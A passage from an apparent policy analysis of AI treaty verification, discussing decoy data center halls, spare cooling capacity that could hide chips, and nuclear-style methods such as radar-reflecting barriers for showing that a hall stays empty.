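A state could also add targets by building halls without AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including $12 billion for the building, land and utilities. An empty hall for 100 megawatts would therefore cost about $1.2 billion, compared with $3.8 billion for a full one. Four such decoys would cost $4.8 billion and reduce the chance that an attacker with four strikes hits the right site from 25% to 20%. Keeping the decoys as warm as real sites would cost extra.

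Spare capacity at real sites is a cheaper way to confuse an attacker. Epoch AI notes that data centers typically average 60–80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. So an attacker can't conclude that part of a site is empty just because it gives off less heat than its cooling equipment could handle.

Spare capacity would also leave a verifier uncertain about what a site holds. Suppose each of the example state's 12 medium sites has cooling for 140,000 H100s, but the state declares only 100,000 at each. The difference might be room for growth or hidden chips. If all 12 sites were full, they would conceal a total of 480,000 H100-equivalents, almost as many as a large site holds. Decoys and spare halls would therefore force inspectors to make more visits. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists limits on the number and size of buildings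 among the methods that reduce the need for inspections.

The state can easily show that a hall is empty. It could seal a list of its empty halls and livestream a walk through whichever one the draw selected. But in the six months between demonstrations, a crew could fill a hall with 100,000 chips by installing only about 70 eight-chip servers a day.

Patton and Podvig's second case study suggests a way to watch a hall continuously. A state that wants to show it has left its nuclear weapons in storage would put barriers with radar reflectors in front of the bunkers, and radar satellites would check whether the barriers had moved. Ordinary shipping containers might also work. The same barriers could block the loading doors of an empty hall, if the hall had no other entrance that servers could fit through.

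An attacker could also tell from the barriers that the hall was empty, so they would suit a state that wanted to prove its spare capacity was harmless, but not one that wanted decoys. A state that wanted decoys would have to tell only the inspectorate which halls were empty and let inspectors check them confidentially. It would also have to send the usual number of trucks and staff to those halls, because an attacker could otherwise identify them as empty by satellite.
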